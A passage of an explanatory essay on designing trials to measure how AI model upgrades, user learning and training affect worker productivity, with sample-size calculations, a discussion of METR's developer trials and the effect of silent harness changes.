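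The log should record the model, harness version, settings, date and user's tenure for every task. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), which examined 325 experiments with coding agents, points out that a researcher can credit a difference to the model or the harness only after identifying both. It also notes that one proposed standard for reporting harnesses leaves out the version and the date. The five coding harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* averaged between 1.5 and 18 new versions a week, and some updates install automatically. Users who noticed a drop in quality usually blamed the model.

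### Keep some teams on the old model

When the supplier releases a new model, the insurer could randomly choose 20 of its 40 claims teams to stay on the old one for six weeks. In the first week, everyone still works as before, so the gap between the groups is close to the model effect. By the sixth week, the teams with the new model have had time to change what they ask for, so the gap also includes some of the interaction. Any improvement in the teams on the old model comes from learning and any general trend in the office's work.

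Drawing whole teams is better than drawing individuals because colleagues share tips and sometimes logins. The firm should also reserve the group before the release, because otherwise too few people may be left to compare, as He and colleagues found. Successive trials don't replace a long-running group, because the gains from separate upgrades need not add up to the total. GitHub, for example, draws a new sample for each experiment and doesn't directly compare its final version with the one it started from.

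### Why METR's second trial became unreliable

It may seem simpler to compare work done with AI and without it, as METR did in both of its trials by drawing lots for each task. The second trial covered 143 projects and more than 800 tasks, but in February 2026 METR reported that its results were an unreliable guide to AI's effect:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
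| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that keen AI users declined to take part, or withheld tasks they might have had to do without AI. The lower pay probably made both more common. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

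Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the gain from AI. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI would reduce her total from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52 percent. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent.

Time also became hard to measure. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while waiting for one, struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent and reaches about 20 percent under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour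 a large effect.

Comparing two models avoids part of this problem because nobody has to work without AI. The 20-hour task might take two hours with the new model and three with the old one, so the developer has little reason to hide it. The firm can reduce that incentive further by not telling developers which model they have, as Jahani and colleagues did with image generators. Hua could compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 because developers who lost the better model could still use the other.

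The advantage shrinks when the new model can do work that the old one can't, because people will want to save that work for the new one. Comparing models also doesn't make it easier to time tasks when people run several agents at once, so counting each team's finished work per week makes more sense than timing each task. The comparison gives only the difference between two models. To estimate what AI adds in total, METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

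### How many workers a trial needs

Workers differ a great deal, which makes small effects hard to see. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each of two groups:

*n* = 2*σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome and *δ* is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size *δ* (80 percent power). Suppose the outcome is the logarithm of weekly output and *σ* is 0.5, so that a worker one standard deviation above the middle produces about 65 percent more than a typical one. A 5 percent difference is about 0.05 on this scale, so

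*n* = 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

The trial needs about 1,570 workers in each group, or 3,140 in all. As a quick check, the "rule of 16" in Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* divides 16 by the square of *δ*/*σ* and gives 1,600 per group. By the same rule, the insurer, with 200 handlers in each group, could detect a difference of about 15 percent.

Most of the variation is between people who were already fast or slow, and earlier records can remove much of it. If a worker's output before the trial has a correlation of *ρ* with her output during it, adjusting for the earlier figure multiplies the sample by 1 − *ρ*². With several weeks of records the saving is larger. For *m* weeks before and *r* weeks after, with the same correlation between any two weeks, the multiplier becomes

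(1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)/*r* − *mρ*²/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Records for each worker | Workers per group, *ρ* = 0.5 | Workers per group, *ρ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One week during the trial | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| One week before, one during | 1,180 | 800 |
| Four weeks before, four during | 350 | 220 |
| Twelve weeks before, six during | 190 | 120 |

The last row suits a trial of AI models, because the earlier records already exist and the old model may not be available for long. With this design, the insurer's 400 handlers are enough to detect a 5 percent difference. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argues more generally for measuring noisy outcomes, such as business profits, repeatedly. But recording the same six weeks in finer detail adds no power. In *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, McKenzie explains that 30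 daily profit figures give no more power than one accurate monthly total.

These figures are optimistic for several reasons. Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between repeated measurements across 20 medical trials, but it fell as the measurements got further apart, and nobody knows what it would be for claims handlers. If a tenth of the remaining variation lies between teams of ten, drawing whole teams instead of individuals nearly doubles the sample needed, and with the same number of people the insurer could detect only effects of about 7 percent or more. Some staff will also leave before the study ends. In simulations with a fairly small effect, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) found that when dropout left 30 percent of the records missing, even a careful calculation overstated a trial's power by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

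A single upgrade may also add much less than 5 percent. Hua's best estimate for merged work was 2.4 percent, and halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. Detecting 2.4 percent would take nearly 7,000 workers in each group with one week of records, or between 500 and 830 with 18 weeks. The difference between two models released a year apart would be much easier to detect. At the 8 percent a year that Merali estimated, fewer than 100 workers in each group would be enough with 18 weeks of records. The insurer would then have to keep some handlers on a year-old model, which would reduce its output if the newer one is better.

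### Replay saved work

Replay needs no extra staff, so it suits small firms. The insurer could save 200 requests from the weeks before a release, run them on both models, and ask handlers to mark the results without knowing which model wrote them. It should run both models in the assistant its staff use, because a model's results depend on the harness, the software that surrounds it. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), average success rates on a set of hard tasks ranged from about 2 to 9 percent depending on the harness.

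One run of each request is not enough. When Liu and Han reran hard coding tasks, 13 percent of outcomes changed. At that rate, 26 of the insurer's 200 results would change between two runs of the same model, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 2.5 percentage points. A new model that was 4 points better could look no better. Running each request five times on each model and comparing the averages request by request cuts the chance variation to about 1.1 points. Claims letters may vary less than hard coding tasks, which the insurer can check by rerunning the old model.

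If the insurer saves another 200 requests after handlers have used the new model for several months, it can replay both sets on both models, provided the old model is still available. This gives it the four combinations needed to measure the model effect, the learning effect and the interaction, as in the image experiments.

A firm that relies on replay alone could overstate the model effect, because people repair bad drafts. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then with one of two randomly assigned models. On their own, GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent. When people answered with the models' help, the 32-point gap shrank to about six points. The gap might close less on longer work, because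 these questions were multiple-choice and took little time.

### Give new staff access on random dates

To measure learning, the firm needs people who have the same model on the same day but different amounts of practice. The insurer could randomly choose when each handler who joins in the same month gets the assistant. The hypothetical figures below show how many claims an average handler closes per month. In this example, the supplier improves the model in month 3.

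| | Month 1 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant from month 1 | 110 | 150 |
| Assistant from month 4 | 100 | 138 |
| No assistant until month 7 | 100 | 120 |

Output in the first group rises by 36 percent between months 1 and 4. The other two groups show where the rise came from:

- Ordinary practice at the job accounts for 20 percent, since handlers without the assistant went from 100 claims to 120.
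- The better model accounts for about 4.5 percent. The assistant raised a first-time user's output by 10 percent in month 1 and by 15 percent in month 4.
- Three months of practice with the assistant account for about 9 percent, the difference between 150 and 138.

The three parts multiply to give the 36 percent. The last group is essential because it shows how much new handlers improve anyway, as customer-support workers did without an assistant.

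Riedl and Weidmann used a similar control. Everyone in their main comparison had worked alone first, so people might have done better with AI because they had warmed up. To check, a randomly chosen group answered a second set of questions alone before getting AI. They did slightly worse the second time, probably because they were tired, so the main comparison slightly understated AI's benefit. A few questions can't show what months of practice add, but a firm can use the same idea over a longer period. New staff are only waiting their turn for AI, so they may also be less likely to refuse to work without it than METR's developers, who were used to having it.

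Some people who get the assistant won't use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that 17.9 percent of the workers with access never used the assistant and 6.2 percent used it in every chat. It therefore estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use. If access raises average output by 5 percent and 82 percent of people use the tool, the gain among users is about 6 percent, provided access doesn't change the output of the rest. The insurer needs the 5 percent figure to decide whether to buy more licences, and the 6 percent figure to judge how much the tool helps those who use it.

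Staggered dates also complicate the sample size calculation. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) provides formulas for such designs and a warning that ignoring the correlation between one person's results over time can make an estimate look far more precise than it is. A firm that hires 30 people a year will learn little from this step within a year.

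### Cross the model with training

In the last step, the firm randomly assigns staff to the old or new model and, separately, to a training course or no course, which gives four groups. The interaction is the new model's gain among trained staff minus its gain among untrained staff, and the average of the two gains is the model's Shapley value. Training's share is calculated the same way.

This design measures the average effects of the model and the course with the same workers. With 785 workers in each of the four groups, 3,140 in all, the firm has the same power to detect a 5 percent average effect of the model as the simple trial had. The interaction is much harder to detect because it is a difference between two differences. Detecting a 5 percent interaction takes about 3,140 workers in each group, or 12,560 in total. With 18 weeks of records on its 400 handlers, the insurer could detect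 an interaction of roughly 8 to 10 percent. It would probably miss an interaction the size of the accountancy firm's, which is about 5 percent on this scale.

A short course also teaches only part of what people learn from months of use, and its benefit may not appear in the average. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, giving students maps of the concepts they were studying narrowed the spread in their results, so a firm should also check whether training helps its weakest users catch up.

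### What remains hard

Suppliers decide how long an old model stays available. OpenAI let business customers keep GPT-4o for seven extra weeks, which is barely enough for step 3 and far too short to compare models a year apart. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep it indefinitely. But the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and people may learn to use open-weight models differently.

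Teams also share know-how. If early starters teach newcomers a third of what they have learned, the trial will miss that third of the learning effect. Sharing can also hide the model effect if staff on the old model use a colleague's access to the new one. Assigning whole offices at random reduces both problems but leaves fewer units to compare, and a firm with two offices can't run the trial that way.

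Silent changes to the product are the hardest to guard against, because the firm may believe it has held the tool fixed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in Anthropic's software, while the underlying models stayed the same. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions until 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write less made the code worse. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation.

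A firm that had kept a group on Opus 4.6 that spring to measure learning would have underestimated the learning, because the tool got worse while people practised. Replaying the same saved tasks every week on the supposedly unchanged model offers some protection against this error. But weeks of internal testing found no problem with the April instruction, and one of Anthropic's broader tests later showed a drop of only 3 percent. If the insurer ran its 200 requests only once a week, it could easily mistake a drop of that size for chance.
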